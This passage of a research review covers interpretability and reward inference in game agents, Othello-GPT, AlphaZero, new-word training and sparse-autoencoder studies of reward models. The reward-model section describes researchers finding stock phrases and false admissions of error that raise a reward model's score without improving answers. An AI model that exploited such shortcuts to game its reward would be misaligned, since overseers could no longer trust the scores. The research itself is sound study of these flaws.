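| conv4a | −5.8 | Red key, 52% |
| conv2a (earlier) | +0.3 | Red key, 75% |

The agent still navigated the maze, although at extreme offsets it more often collected nothing. Average activity normally rises as the agent collects objects, so the researcher suggests that a positive offset makes the network respond as it would later in the game. This fits the switch from blue to green in conv4a. But red comes after green, and selecting red in that layer required a negative offset. The researcher suspects some kind of wraparound and concedes that it is hard to predict which offset will select which object.

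### Places still to visit

Within single channels, activations were strongly negative over the parts of the maze where the agent still had to go. When the agent collected an object, the activations around that spot rose to nearly zero. Over one game, the average activation of one conv4a channel rose from −12.6 to −0.8.

The researcher then set the activations to zero in three arms of the four-armed maze. The walls had not moved, but the agent went to the remaining arm every time, whichever objects the zeroed arms held. Zeroing 13 of the 32 channels was enough, and leaving out one of those 13 could lower the success rate by up to 25%.

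This is better evidence than the offsets because zero is within these channels' normal range. It also narrows the claim about activation levels. The edit worked on places regardless of what was in them, so the channels mark where to go, and something else must determine which object comes first.

Some channels in the first layer responded to particular objects. Five identified the blue key with over 90% accuracy, five the red key and three the gem. The later layers lacked a separate channel for each target. But a linear probe on all of conv3a, one of those layers, could identify the current target with 99.3% accuracy, so the target could be read from a weighted sum of many activations.

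However, the screen also shows which keys are left, so a probe might need only the image. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* tested for this problem in an agent trained in Craftax, a game inspired by Minecraft. Linear probes on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals accurately, but probes on the raw observation did just as well, and steering with the probes' directions did not redirect the agent. Changing its weights worked better. The experimenter retrained copies of the agent on single tasks, such as killing cows, then moved between 500 and 50,000 of a copy's 5 million weights into the original, which then did the task as well as the copy. Searching only that agent's activations for goals would have found nothing to edit.

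### Why the sparse autoencoders found no latent per object

Shared channels might still contain separate features in superposition. The thesis therefore includes a test with five sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for conv3a and five for conv4a, each with four times as many latents as the layer had channels. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the real activations, the agent's performance was 102% of the original at conv3a and 99.6% at conv4a. But the latents behaved like the channels, in that setting one latent to different values at one spot in the maze could draw the agent towards different objects, and no set of latents divided the objects up between them.

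The researcher concludes that the sharing is a real property of the network. That may be right, but SAE training does little to separate targets that the network encodes as different strengths along one direction. If the strength is 1 for blue, 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for the gem, a single latent can reconstruct all four exactly, and splitting it into four would not reduce the error. The SAE for a 32-channel layer also has 128 latents, and 64 would be enough to copy every channel, with one latent for positive values and one for negative. The sparsity penalty discourages copying, but copying would also produce near-perfect reconstruction.

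Most of the successful edits to single channels and latents needed values beyond the 99.9th percentile of normal activity, so they may rely on responses that the network never uses in play. The thesis also covers only one game and one small network, mostly at a single checkpoint. The negative regions appeared at other checkpoints too, but the details of individual channels changed.

### Scoring latents against human concepts

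Other SAE work on game-playing networks starts from a list of human concepts and counts how many the latents cover. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that sorts nine objects into four buckets. A hidden rule assigns each shape to a bucket, and the agent is told only whether each move is accepted. The two possible rules assign each shape to different buckets, so the agent can try one rule and switch if its first move fails.

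They tested eight concepts, one for each shape and each bucket. For each concept, they grouped the latents whose firings were correct at least 80% of the time, then measured how often at least one of them fired when the concept was present. This recall was 100% for buckets and 78.5% for shapes. But the latents in a group fired wrongly in different cases, so when any of them fired, the concept was present only 51% of the time for buckets and 72% for shapes. If the agent uses the four buckets equally often, each bucket's group fires on about half of all decisions. The SAE had also learned to predict the agent's choices, which may have favoured the buckets.

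Some latents were more specific than any of the eight concepts. One fired when the agent began an episode by sending a circle to bucket 1, a guess that was right about half the time. That latent represents a step in a strategy, which a list of shapes and buckets doesn't include.

Tan and colleagues counted a latent as on whenever it was above zero, which would miss a code like the one in Heist. If a latent fired at different strengths for all four objects, and the objects were equally common, each object would account for only a quarter of the times it fired. The latent would therefore fail the 80% test for all of them.

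In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) worked in the other direction, first picking features they could interpret in the chess network Leela Chess Zero and then writing a rule to test each one. The features came from models related to SAEs that approximate a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

| What the feature seemed to detect | Precision | Recall |
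|---|---|---|
| An opposing knight | 100% | 100% |
| A piece that one of its own pawns can capture | 97.0% | 86.6% |
| The destination of its preferred move | 99.2% | 78.7% |
| A check that will cost it a rook or queen | 71.5% | 11.6% |
| A checkmate threat by the opposing queen | 67.0% | 10.0% |

When one of these features fires, its human description is usually correct, but the features for tactical ideas do not fire in most of the cases their descriptions cover. Lin and colleagues attribute this to feature splitting, in which several features each represent part of a concept. They chose which features to test, so the table cannot show what share of all chess concepts the network's features cover.

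Karvonen and colleagues measured coverage in 2024 on networks trained to continue written records of chess games. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), their best SAEs scored 0.85 when groups of high-precision latents reconstructed the board, but only 0.48 when a single latent had to identify each property. Pieces still on their starting squares can inflate the group score, because anyone could guess their positions without following the game. In an early layer, where probes found little information about the board, the group score fell from 0.52 to 0.01 once the researchers excluded these pieces.

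### A Sokoban network that encodes future pushes

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto target squares and cannot pull them, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of how one network plans its pushes. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2026) extended their analysis. The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid laid over the board, and the network updates them several times per move.

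Only eight of these channels mainly mark objects, most often the targets. Another 59, the path channels, hold the plan. Strong activity on a square in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. When Taufeeque and colleagues edited the channels for box movements to make the agent take a different action, they succeeded 86% of the time. Erasing what the path channels stored from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels.

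A feature list that describes only the current board would leave out most of what the box channels represent. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activity from the positions of the agent, floor, boxes and targets. For the box channels, the correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.21. Adding the future moves of the boxes and the agent raised it to 0.66. For the eight object channels, the same addition raised the correlation only from 0.71 to 0.77.

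The network builds a plan from both ends. Its first filters put activity at the boxes and targets. At each update, other filters extend a path by one square, forwards from a box or backwards from a target, and sometimes add a turn. If a path runs into a wall, it picks up a negative value that spreads back along the path and erases it until another route can grow. If two directions compete on one square, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When two boxes must cross the same square in different directions, a separate long-term channel stores the later push until the earlier one is finished.

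*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), an earlier study that used probes on the same network, found a plan that affected the network's actions but no evidence of several plans at once. The channels, however, show two competing routes at the same time.

In this code, the goal is a set of marked squares together with filters that grow paths out of them. This goal differs slightly from the training reward, which gave +1 for each box placed on a target, +10 for solving the level and −0.1 for every step. The step penalty should favour short routes, but path activity does not encode a route's length. The agent usually takes a short route because activity spreads one square at a time, so a short route connects first.

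Taufeeque and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations by writing two unfinished routes into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When each lacked its last two squares, the network chose the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter route lacked two, it chose the shorter. The network therefore favours routes that connect early and strongly, although "take the shortest route" describes the agent well in ordinary play. The researchers call it a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to achieve a learned objective, and regard this difference from the training reward as benign.

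Four networks trained with other random seeds developed the same kinds of channel in similar numbers, but the maze agents' choice of colour channel varied with the seed. Much of the Sokoban network is still unexplained, including 21 unlabelled channels and cases where moving the agent by one square changes the plan for no apparent reason.

### What a weighted sum of these features can express

Suppose again that one latent f has the value 1 for blue, 2 for green, 3 for red and 4 for the gem. A reward w·f can rank the objects in that order or in reverse, but it cannot put green or red first. With three or more latents whose levels vary in different ways, a weighted sum plus a constant can give the four objects any values. The accurate probe suggests that the Heist network's latents vary enough for this.

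The offset results are harder to capture, because the ranking changes with the state of the network. As a toy model of conv4a, let reaching the blue key be worth 3, the green key x and the red key −x, where x is the offset. The agent then prefers blue at 0, green at +4.8 and red at −5.8, as observed. In general form, with φᵢ(s) equal to 1 when the agent reaches object i, this reward is

r(s, x) = Σᵢ (aᵢ + bᵢx) φᵢ(s)

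It multiplies an internal level by a fact about the maze, which a list of objects with fixed weights cannot do. Fixed weights could reproduce the usual order if the blue key were worth the most and later rewards were discounted. But the locks in ordinary mazes force that order, so we cannot tell from the agent's behaviour there whether it prefers it.

Targets coded by position also need a product, as the cheese did. Their locations may not be linear features either, since Arghal and colleagues found that a language model encoded the agent's and the goal's positions non-linearly. A weighted sum can still reward progress in Heist, because the channel average rises from −12.6 to −0.8 as the agent collects objects. A positive weight on that average would reward having less left to collect, a concept missing from the list of four objects, but it would not specify what to collect next.

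In Sokoban, the path channels would make a poor reward basis for a different reason. They encode what the agent is about to do, so a reward for "this box will be pushed right" would only restate its behaviour, as in Rawat and Rust's extreme example. The object channels are a better starting point. If b_ij and t_ij map the boxes and targets, then Σ_ij b_ij t_ij counts the boxes on targets. This sum matches what the designers rewarded, but it again multiplies two learned features.

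## Concepts people had to learn from machines: Othello, chess and new words

Expressing a reward for reaching the cheese, or for putting boxes on targets, required multiplying two learned features. Researchers needed a similar product when they looked for the board inside a network trained on Othello, but no longer needed it once they described the board in different terms.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

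Othello players take turns placing black or white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. The model received each game only as a list of squares, with no information about boards, colours or rules, and learned to predict a legal next move. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. Another copy, trained only on games that began with three of the four opening moves, had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorised games cannot explain the result.

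Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% for an untrained network. Probes that were small neural networks got the error down to 1.7%. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represented the board in an essentially nonlinear way.

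In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) kept the linear probe but changed the labels. They labeled a disc "mine" if it belonged to the player whose turn it was and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent.

| Probe | Labels | Accuracy at the best layer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
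| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

Both teams checked that the model uses what the probes found. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations step by step until the output of their nonlinear probe showed a board with one disc flipped, then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on that altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 wrong or missing moves, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked even for positions that no legal game can reach. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect by adding a single vector at each layer, averaging 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the edit.

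### Why only one vocabulary is linear

For an occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let p be +1 on Black's turns and −1 on White's. The disc's colour b, with +1 for black and −1 for white, is then

b = p × m

Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between the two vocabularies, so they carry the same information. But no weighted sum αm + βp + c gives the colour. The sum would have to be positive when m and p are equal and negative when they differ. Adding the two equal cases gives 2c, so c would have to be positive, but adding the two unequal cases also gives 2c, so c would have to be negative. If a network stores m and p along separate directions, a linear probe for colour must therefore fail, while a nonlinear probe can compute their product. A linear probe fitted only to Black's turns would succeed, because b and m are equal on those turns.

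The 75% score is close to what this account predicts. In Li and colleagues' data, roughly 53% of squares are empty, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every piece at random would score about 76%.

"Mine" and "yours" suit the model better than black and white because the rule for a legal move is then the same for both players, instead of needing one version for each colour. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) notes that the model in effect alternates between playing White and playing Black. Nanda and colleagues present the original black and white labels as an example of "projecting our preconceptions". They also imagine a network that computes gravity and stores the square of the distance between two objects. This is either a nonlinear code for distance or a linear code for squared distance, depending on which quantity the observer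 considers natural.

Nanda and colleagues also found a linear feature for discs that had just been flipped, and editing it changed the predicted moves. Late in the game, the model often got the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the full board, so it can probably find them without first working out the full board.

The labels an investigator uses could change which goal she infers. Suppose an agent wants as many discs of its own as possible. Its reward is Σ mᵢ in its own terms, a plain sum over squares. The same reward becomes p Σ bᵢ in terms of black and white, which no fixed weights on the colours can express. An investigator who watched the agent play only as Black would conclude that it likes black discs. If she watched equal numbers of games on each side, the evidence would cancel and she would probably find no preference, as the observer of the red-channel agent did. Adding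 p to her list of features would not help unless she also allowed products of features. This agent is hypothetical, since Othello-GPT learned from random moves and was not trained to win.

### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

"Mine" and "yours" were ordinary words that the first investigators hadn't tried, but chess programs may use concepts that have no word. AlphaZero, built by DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. Its network suggests moves and estimates who will win, and a tree search uses both to explore possible continuations.

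In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues found many correspondences between human chess concepts and the network's representations. The strength of such correspondences may depend on the layer. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), which studies a different chess network, reports 80–85% accuracy for human concepts in early layers but only 50–65% in deeper ones, which are closer to the choice of move. The Othello results are a reason to interpret the lower figure cautiously, since the deeper layers may have dropped the concepts or may hold them in a form that the probes did not fit.

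Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched without a list of human concepts. They represent a concept as a vector v in the activations of one layer. From a given position, AlphaZero's search prefers one line of play and rejects others. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ,ⱼ the activations at the same depth in a rejected line that branches off at move j. They then solve

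minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ,ⱼ for every t and j considered

Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, leaves most entries at zero, like the penalty in a sparse autoencoder. A vector of zeros satisfies every inequality as written, so a working version has to require some positive gap. The inequality reverses for plans meant to prevent something. Schut and colleagues skip pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may be arbitrary.

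This is very close to inverse reinforcement learning. The activations serve as the reward features, and v weights them so that the line AlphaZero chose scores higher than the lines it rejected. But each v accounts for only one plan from one starting position. AlphaZero's training reward was the result of the game, so v is more likely to describe a means of winning, such as better-placed pieces, than a goal in itself.

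Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero learned late by using positions where two strong versions of it disagreed about the best move. They concentrated on two layers where activations from AlphaZero's games spanned more dimensions than activations from grandmasters' games (8,269 versus 7,857 in one of the layers).

### Two filters

Many of the vectors applied to only one position or represented something already known, so the researchers first filtered them by whether they could be taught. For each vector, they collected prototypes, which are positions where the vector also separates the preferred line from a rejected one. They took an early version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of these positions, trained it to imitate the final version's moves on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Training on a useful concept's prototypes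 should help it more than the same amount of training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

The second filter was novelty. Let h₁, h₂, … be the main directions of variation in the layer's activations on human games, and a₁, a₂, … those on AlphaZero's games. The novelty score compares how well the first k of each can rebuild v:

N_k(v) = min_β ‖v − Σᵢ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σᵢ γᵢaᵢ‖²

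Schut and colleagues kept a concept only if the score was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1%. Fewer than 2% of the original vectors passed both filters. The score is based on games, so an idea that grandmasters know but that seldom arises in their games could still count as novel. Neither filter tests whether changing the activations along v would change AlphaZero's move.

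### Teaching four grandmasters

The pupils were four grandmasters, all current or former holders of world championship titles. Each first solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations and solved new puzzles from the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles shared a concept or gave the concepts names. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

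| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Overall, they went from 25% correct to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, and Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12. That looks too small, because whole-puzzle changes that match these counts give a standard error of at least 0.3 by the usual formula. Even with this larger error, the gain is more than twice its standard error.

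The bigger weakness is that the human study had no comparison group. The AI student was compared with one trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero puzzles. Seeing a dozen strange solutions may simply have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but doubt that such experienced players would be easy to prime, and they call the study a proof of concept.

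In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural central square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which led Black to push a pawn to drive it away, and then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king just enough for White to give up the queen several moves later and come out better. The grandmaster's score on that concept rose from none of four puzzles to two of four. Yet Schut and colleagues say it is unclear what the puzzles have in common for AlphaZero, and that any short label would oversimplify it.

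An investigator could still use such a concept to describe AlphaZero's play. She could include the number v·z in a weighted sum like any other feature, and it may predict choices that no human chess term predicts. She could then calculate the reward in every position, but she could not explain what was being rewarded.

### Adding a word to a language model

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, propose giving such concepts new names. They assume that machines' concepts differ from people's, even where the two seem to match. For example, researchers found a unit in a language model that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think a new word would have been better, because the familiar one encourages people to assume that the unit matches the human concept.

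"We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary" argues that new words are useful even if a long enough description in ordinary English can express anything, because long descriptions are hard to combine. Someone who has the word "house" can form "houseboat" and "courthouse". The paper also disputes the view that larger models will come to share our concepts anyway, and predicts that superhuman systems will widen the gap between their concepts and ours.

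Their method adds one new word w to a model's vocabulary. A language model turns each word into a list of numbers, its embedding, before processing it. Training changes only the embedding of w. Each training example has a prompt containing w, a response to prefer and one to avoid, so w comes to mean whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the ones to avoid.

They tried this on Gemma, a small Google model. When asked for answers within a set range of lengths, up to 1,000 words, Gemma never complied on the test questions. When a trained word replaced "ensure" in the prompt, it complied far more often. They also trained a word for diversity and tested it by asking Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without the word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, and even after 100 guesses its chance of hitting a randomly chosen target was only about 20%. Guessing uniformly at random gives a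 69% chance after ten guesses. With the word, Gemma's guesses were much more varied.

Both words communicate a human concept to the model, and a third was meant to communicate one of the model's concepts to people. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma score its own answers and trained a word on the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Answers averaged 3.8 out of 5 when the prompt asked for ones that were "extremely" this word, and 3.2 when it asked for "extremely not". In one "extremely not" answer, Gemma refused to give a recipe for tiramisu, which fits the low scores it often gave to refusals.

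### Asking the model what the word means

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts, including short answers, flattery and wrong answers. On average, using the word moved a newer Gemma model 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. They then asked the model to explain each word, although it had never seen a definition. They tested each explanation by putting it in the prompt in place of the word and measuring whether it produced the behaviour.

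Full descriptions achieved 83% on average, but a stronger model had written them by summarising Gemma's answers to twelve questions. Single synonyms chosen by Gemma did much worse, achieving only 39% even when the best one was used for each concept. The word for frequent use of "like" had an effect of 103%, but its description had an effect of only 32%.

For the word trained on wrong answers, the description scored higher than the word itself, at 127% against 103%. The description specified random words, cut-off sentences and misspellings. Such answers are wrong, but "broken answer" and "incorrect answer" are different concepts, and a judge who scores only wrongness can't tell them apart. More than one concept can fit the examples a word is learned from, just as more than one goal can fit an agent's behaviour.

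In an informal test, Gemma listed a strange synonym, "lack", for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median response of Gemini, a much larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym.

An outside test by Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, was less favourable to the method. They trained one word for short answers and another for child-friendly ones on the model Mistral 7B. The word for short answers worked about as well as a plain instruction (95.5% against 94.8% of the gap), but the child-friendly word did worse (69% against 86%). Using both words together reduced the child-friendly effect to 23%, even though the method's main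 selling point is that words can be combined. When asked what the child-friendly word meant, the model sometimes replied with made-up words such as "poornessily", which Park and colleagues suspect were failed attempts to produce the new word.

New words should matter most where no plain instruction exists. Hewitt and colleagues came closest to testing this when they tried to get answers with a higher probability under Gemini than a reference answer, a property people cannot easily see. They got such answers 67% of the time with a trained word, and 28% with five examples in the prompt.

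### Using a concept without understanding it

A person can use the word "lack" to shorten Gemini's answers without knowing why it works. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it. This may not matter for controlling a model, but it does matter for judging its goals. If an investigator found that a model pursued whatever one trained word stands for, she could perhaps strengthen or weaken that pursuit, but she could not say whether anyone should want it or what it would lead to in a situation unlike the training examples.

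Their answer is that a good new word should name something just beyond what people already understand, close enough to learn with help. Schut and colleagues chose world champions as pupils for the same reason. Keeping concepts within the pupil's reach makes success more likely, but it also selects against the most foreign concepts. An earlier AlphaZero had to be able to learn from a vector before any person saw it. The 97.6% that failed may include both meaningless vectors and concepts too far from anything the earlier AlphaZero had learned, and the experiment provides no way to distinguish them.

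Keeping only the teachable concepts is a reasonable way to look for chess lessons, where missing a concept does no harm. Someone trying to find out what goal a network is pursuing cannot study only those concepts, because the goal may be defined in terms of the others. She could keep the unteachable vectors as reward features and test whether they predict behaviour before trying to work out what they mean.

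## Describing reward models with dictionary features

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a number for how good the answer is. Developers use that number as the reward when they train a language model on human feedback. Because the output is a reward by construction, investigators don't have to work out whether it stands for a goal, a belief or a plan, as they did with features in maze and chess networks. This makes reward models a good place to test whether SAE latents can serve as a reward basis.

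### From comparisons to a weighted sum

Developers usually start with a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number r(x, y) for a prompt x and an answer y. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt. If they chose y⁺ over y⁻, training minimises the average of

L = −ln [1 / (1 + exp(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺)))]

The fraction is the noisy-choice model with two options and β = 1, so training a reward model is a kind of IRL in which the annotator is the agent. Only the differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt matter, so a single score, such as −7, means nothing by itself.

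The new last layer is linear, and computes r = w·h + b from the activations h at the end of the answer. Suppose an SAE rebuilds h as ĥ from latents with directions dᵢ and strengths fᵢ. Then, apart from a constant,

r = Σᵢ (w·dᵢ) fᵢ + w·(h − ĥ)

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) uses the first term to give each latent a fixed weight, w·dᵢ, which an investigator can calculate without running the model. The second term is the part of the score that the latents miss. It may be large with an ordinary SAE, since w is only one of thousands of directions the SAE is trained to reconstruct. *IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) reduces it by adding a penalty on (w·h − w·ĥ)² during SAE training.

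In some reward models, a latent has no fixed weight. ArmoRM, for example, scores answers on 19 objectives and combines the scores in proportions that depend on the prompt. A latent's weight therefore changes with the prompt, as the mouse's weight on cheese seemed to change with the maze.

### What feedback taught three small models

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, looked for traces of a reward inside language models trained on it. In their main experiment, three small models learned to continue film reviews in a positive tone. The reward followed a known formula, which added up human ratings of individual words (from −4 to +4), divided the total by five and capped the result at ±10.

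The researchers trained SAEs on the five layers whose weights had changed most during feedback training. They collected groups of three sentences, such as "That movie was great", "okay" and "awful". They used the distance between the SAE outputs for "great" and "okay" as the model's implicit reward for "great", and the same distance with a minus sign for "awful". They then trained a linear probe to predict these rewards from the SAE outputs and compared its predictions with the original word ratings.

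The probes' values matched the word ratings poorly. The rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, was 0.093 for the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. For example, "precious" was rated 2.7, but one probe gave it −0.81. Yet the probes got the sign right for 76–82% of positive words and 84–92% of negative ones. If positive and negative words were about equally common, that alone should produce a correlation of at least 0.3, so the two results are hard to reconcile unless they come from different sets of words. The signs are also weak evidence about the reward, because the researchers supplied the minus sign themselves and most language models can tell praise from criticism.

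Other models were trained on pairs of answers to be either helpful and harmless or toxic. For these models, the probes only had to classify texts as positive or negative, and they were right at least 99.8% of the time. But a language model had rewritten the texts to be more or less harmful, and a network could represent that difference without any feedback training. Running the same probes on the models from before that training would show how much the feedback had added.

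Marks and colleagues also asked GPT-4 which latents were relevant to the film-review task, then set those latents to zero. Average reward fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in one model and from 2.07 to 1.96 in another, and did not change in the third. Most of what the models had learned about earning reward must therefore lie outside the latents GPT-4 picked.

### Scoring answers with latents alone

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, removed the unexplained term by building the SAE into the reward model, which they call SARM. They first trained an SAE on the middle layer of a Llama 3 language model, using about a billion tokens of ordinary web text. They then discarded every later layer and the SAE's decoder, and attached a linear layer to the code. The score is exactly

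r = Σᵢ wᵢ zᵢ

where zᵢ is the strength of latent i. In the larger version, at most 192 of about 65,000 latents can be active at once, so every score is a sum of at most 192 terms.

This loses little accuracy. On RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models pick the best answer, SARM scored 73.6. An ordinary reward model from the project that supplied SARM's preference data scored 71.8, although it has nearly twice as many parameters. About 70% of SARM's lead comes from one of the six categories, which tests how a model handles equally good answers. SARM did slightly worse on safety, with 91.3 against 94.2.

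It is less clear how much the SAE contributes. When Zhang and colleagues replaced its encoder with a randomly initialised layer of the same size, the model still scored 68.4. The encoder also stayed frozen during SARM's training while the layers feeding into it changed, so those layers could learn to use the latents in new ways. They probably had to, because SARM scores answers from the middle of the network, and Nadaf found that in the ordinary reward model the gap between two answers reached half its final size only about nine-tenths of the way through. A latent may therefore mean something different in the finished reward model than it did in the original language model.

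To test whether they could use the weights to control the model, the researchers picked the latent most closely associated with safe answers and multiplied its weight by a constant. Scores rose for the preferred answers to safety questions and barely changed for everything else. This result is partly guaranteed, because the weight has no effect on answers that do not activate the latent. The researchers report the shift in scores, but not how often the model's choice between two answers changed.

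*SparseRM*, by Liu, Li and colleagues, also builds a reward model on SAE latents, for developers with limited resources. *SteerRM* (2026) instead describes a way to correct existing reward models without retraining. The method uses pairs of answers that differ in format or style to find the latents that respond to format, then suppresses those latents during scoring.

### Ranking latents by what annotators chose

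Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, used preference labels to find the latents that matter for safety. They trained two small reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers, and an SAE with 16,384 latents on each. For each latent they added up its activity over all the chosen answers, hᵢ⁺, and all the rejected ones, hᵢ⁻, then calculated

sᵢ = (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻) / (hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ + C)

The constant C is the average of hᵢ⁺ + hᵢ⁻ over all latents and keeps rarely active latents from getting extreme scores. GPT-4o then rated the top latents from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept the 32 that got a 5.

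To check whether these latents mattered, they scored each preference pair by how much more the chosen answer activated the safe latents than the rejected answer did, and how much less it activated the unsafe ones. They reversed the labels of the highest-scoring pairs and trained new reward models. The table gives results for the smaller model with 5% of the labels reversed.

| Labels reversed | Safety accuracy | Chat accuracy |
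|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 89.4% |
| Random pairs | 92.8% | 84.1% |
| Pairs picked by reward gap | 77.7% | 57.5% |
| Pairs picked by safety latents | 71.8% | 91.3% |

Reversing even 0.5% of the labels, roughly 500 pairs, lowered safety accuracy to 83.1%. The latents clearly identify the examples from which a reward model learns about safety. Using the latents to clean the data helped less. Removing the lowest-scoring 4% of pairs raised safety accuracy by about two percentage points.

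The score sᵢ does not use the reward model's final weights, so it measures which latents correlate with the annotators' choices, not how much each one contributes to the reward. GPT-4o described the top-ranked latent as capturing content that promotes harmful, explicit or discriminatory material, yet its score of 0.59 means that it was more active in the answers people chose. The latent may respond to sentences that condemn such material. If so, the description identifies the topic but misstates the attitude towards it, which is the more important thing to get right for a reward feature.

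### A useless answer with a high score

Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, studied an existing reward model with about 7 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on six of its layers and looked at the 2,000 pairs of answers with the largest gaps in reward. They used a fast approximation to narrow 32,000 latents per layer to 300, then removed those one at a time to measure each one's actual effect on the reward.

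Several of the most influential latents responded to stock phrases. One was active on "No problem!" after a "Thank you", and others were active when the assistant admitted that the user was right. Latents for web addresses, repeated text and "I don't know" lowered the score, and the answer "I don't know" scored lower than an insulting joke. Riggs and Brinkmann used this knowledge to write answers that scored higher without being better. Adding "Thank you. No problem!" or a false admission of error to a correct answer about the capital of France raised its score considerably.

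These experiments are better evidence than a list of active latents, because the researchers predicted which text would raise the score and then tested the prediction. But removing latents, even several at once, seldom eliminated the gap between two answers. The researchers also found latents that seemed to represent film titles and famous names but that they could not exploit, and they suspect that these respond to items in a list.

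One commenter counted how often the phrases appeared in the training data. Web addresses appeared only in the rejected answer in 940 pairs and only in the chosen one in 199, so a rule against them would pick the chosen answer in 83% of these pairs. For "I don't know" the figure is 58%. The commenter suggested that the model might judge ordinary answers more sensibly than these artificial ones. Another asked whether anyone could have found the same shortcuts by reading high-scoring answers without an SAE. Riggs replied that latents help isolate the cause, since someone who shortens an answer may also remove its final punctuation without realizing that it matters.

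### Latents from the preference data

An investigator can also apply an SAE to the preference data, without a reward model. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) did this for seven datasets in *What's In My Human Feedback?*. They used a general-purpose text model to turn each answer into a list of numbers, subtracted one answer's numbers from the other's in each pair, and trained a small SAE on the differences. The SAE had 32 latents, with about four active per pair. A language model named each latent from five examples, and a regression estimated how each latent affected the choice between answers of equal length.

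The latents predicted people's choices with a score of 0.672, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A reward model trained on the same data scored 0.766. On average, the latents achieved about two-thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics questions, because the text representations they used probably do not encode correctness.

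Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences that can be measured with a dataset from those that people express in it. If both answers in every pair are secular, or both are traditional, the dataset cannot be used to measure a preference between the two. In the Arena dataset, where users vote on chatbot answers, the strongest preference was against refusals, which won 31 percentage points less often. Many of these votes favoured toxic answers. Reversing the labels of the 1,000 pairs with the strongest refusal feature raised a reward model's accuracy on safety questions from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing gives 25%) without harming its other abilities.

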